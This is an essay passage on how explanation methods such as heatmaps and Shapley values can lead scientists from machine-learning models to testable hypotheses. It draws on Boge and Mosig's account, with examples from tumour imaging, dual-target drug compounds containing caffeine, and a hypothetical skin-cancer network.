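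On their account, a scientist combines an explanation method's output with knowledge of the subject to form a hypothesis, then looks for an observation that the hypothesis predicts and its rivals rule out. The observation should come from a new experiment, because the original data may be misleading in a way that affects both the network and the map.

Boge and Mosig first discuss a network that detects tumours in images of tissue. Schuhmacher and colleagues, who built it, suggested that the regions highlighted in its heatmaps were tumours. But the network might have been responding to bright pixels instead, so they stained the tissue samples with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours. The results fitted the heatmaps. This is a much better test than looking at the images again, but as Boge and Mosig acknowledge, the researchers learned about the network from it, not about cancer.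 In another study, heatmaps for a particular type of tumour matched what biologists already knew about how it develops, so they supported the existing explanation without leading to a new one.

In the study that meets all of Boge and Mosig's requirements, Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on one target in the body from those that act on two. Pharmacologists would like to know why compounds differ in this way. The researchers used Shapley values to find which parts of each molecule mattered most to the prediction. In several compounds with two targets, the highlighted atoms formed a caffeine molecule within the larger one. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which suggests that they used caffeine to predict two targets.

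This led to the chemical hypothesis that the caffeine part causes such compounds to act on two targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of other caffeine-based compounds, which did act on both targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is that caffeine is connected to this behaviour.

The study is a good example of how an attribution method can lead to a claim about the world, but the evidence for the causal claim is limited. The 2008 study shows that certain compounds with caffeine have two targets. To show that caffeine is responsible, researchers would need to compare many compounds with and without it, or remove it from a compound and test what remains, as Boge and Mosig propose. The finding may also be narrow, since in earlier work, models that Feldmann and a colleague had trained on one pair of targets typically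 did no better than guessing on another pair. The study also used random forests and molecules. Each highlighted atom in a molecule has a definite identity, which makes it much easier to turn into a hypothesis than a bright patch in a photograph.

In Sullivan's terms, link uncertainty is low if the mole network relies on irregular outlines, because dermatologists already have evidence that these are related to cancer. But they would then learn little about cancer from the network. They could learn more if it relied on a sign they didn't know about. The existing evidence about the appearance of moles would not cover that sign, and researchers would have to identify it before they could study it. Knowing which features the network uses is therefore most important when researchers could learn the most from it.

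Suppose a network that diagnoses skin cancer had saliency maps that were bright over the healthy skin beside malignant moles, and tests with edited photographs confirmed that the network used this skin. The cancer might change the surrounding skin, or the network might use the skin to correct for lighting. To test these explanations, a hospital could photograph a new group of patients under identical lighting and train two networks, one with the surrounding skin visible and one without. If the skin no longer improved the predictions, lighting would be the likely explanation. If it still did, pathologists would have a reason to examine samples of the skin for changes in its cells.
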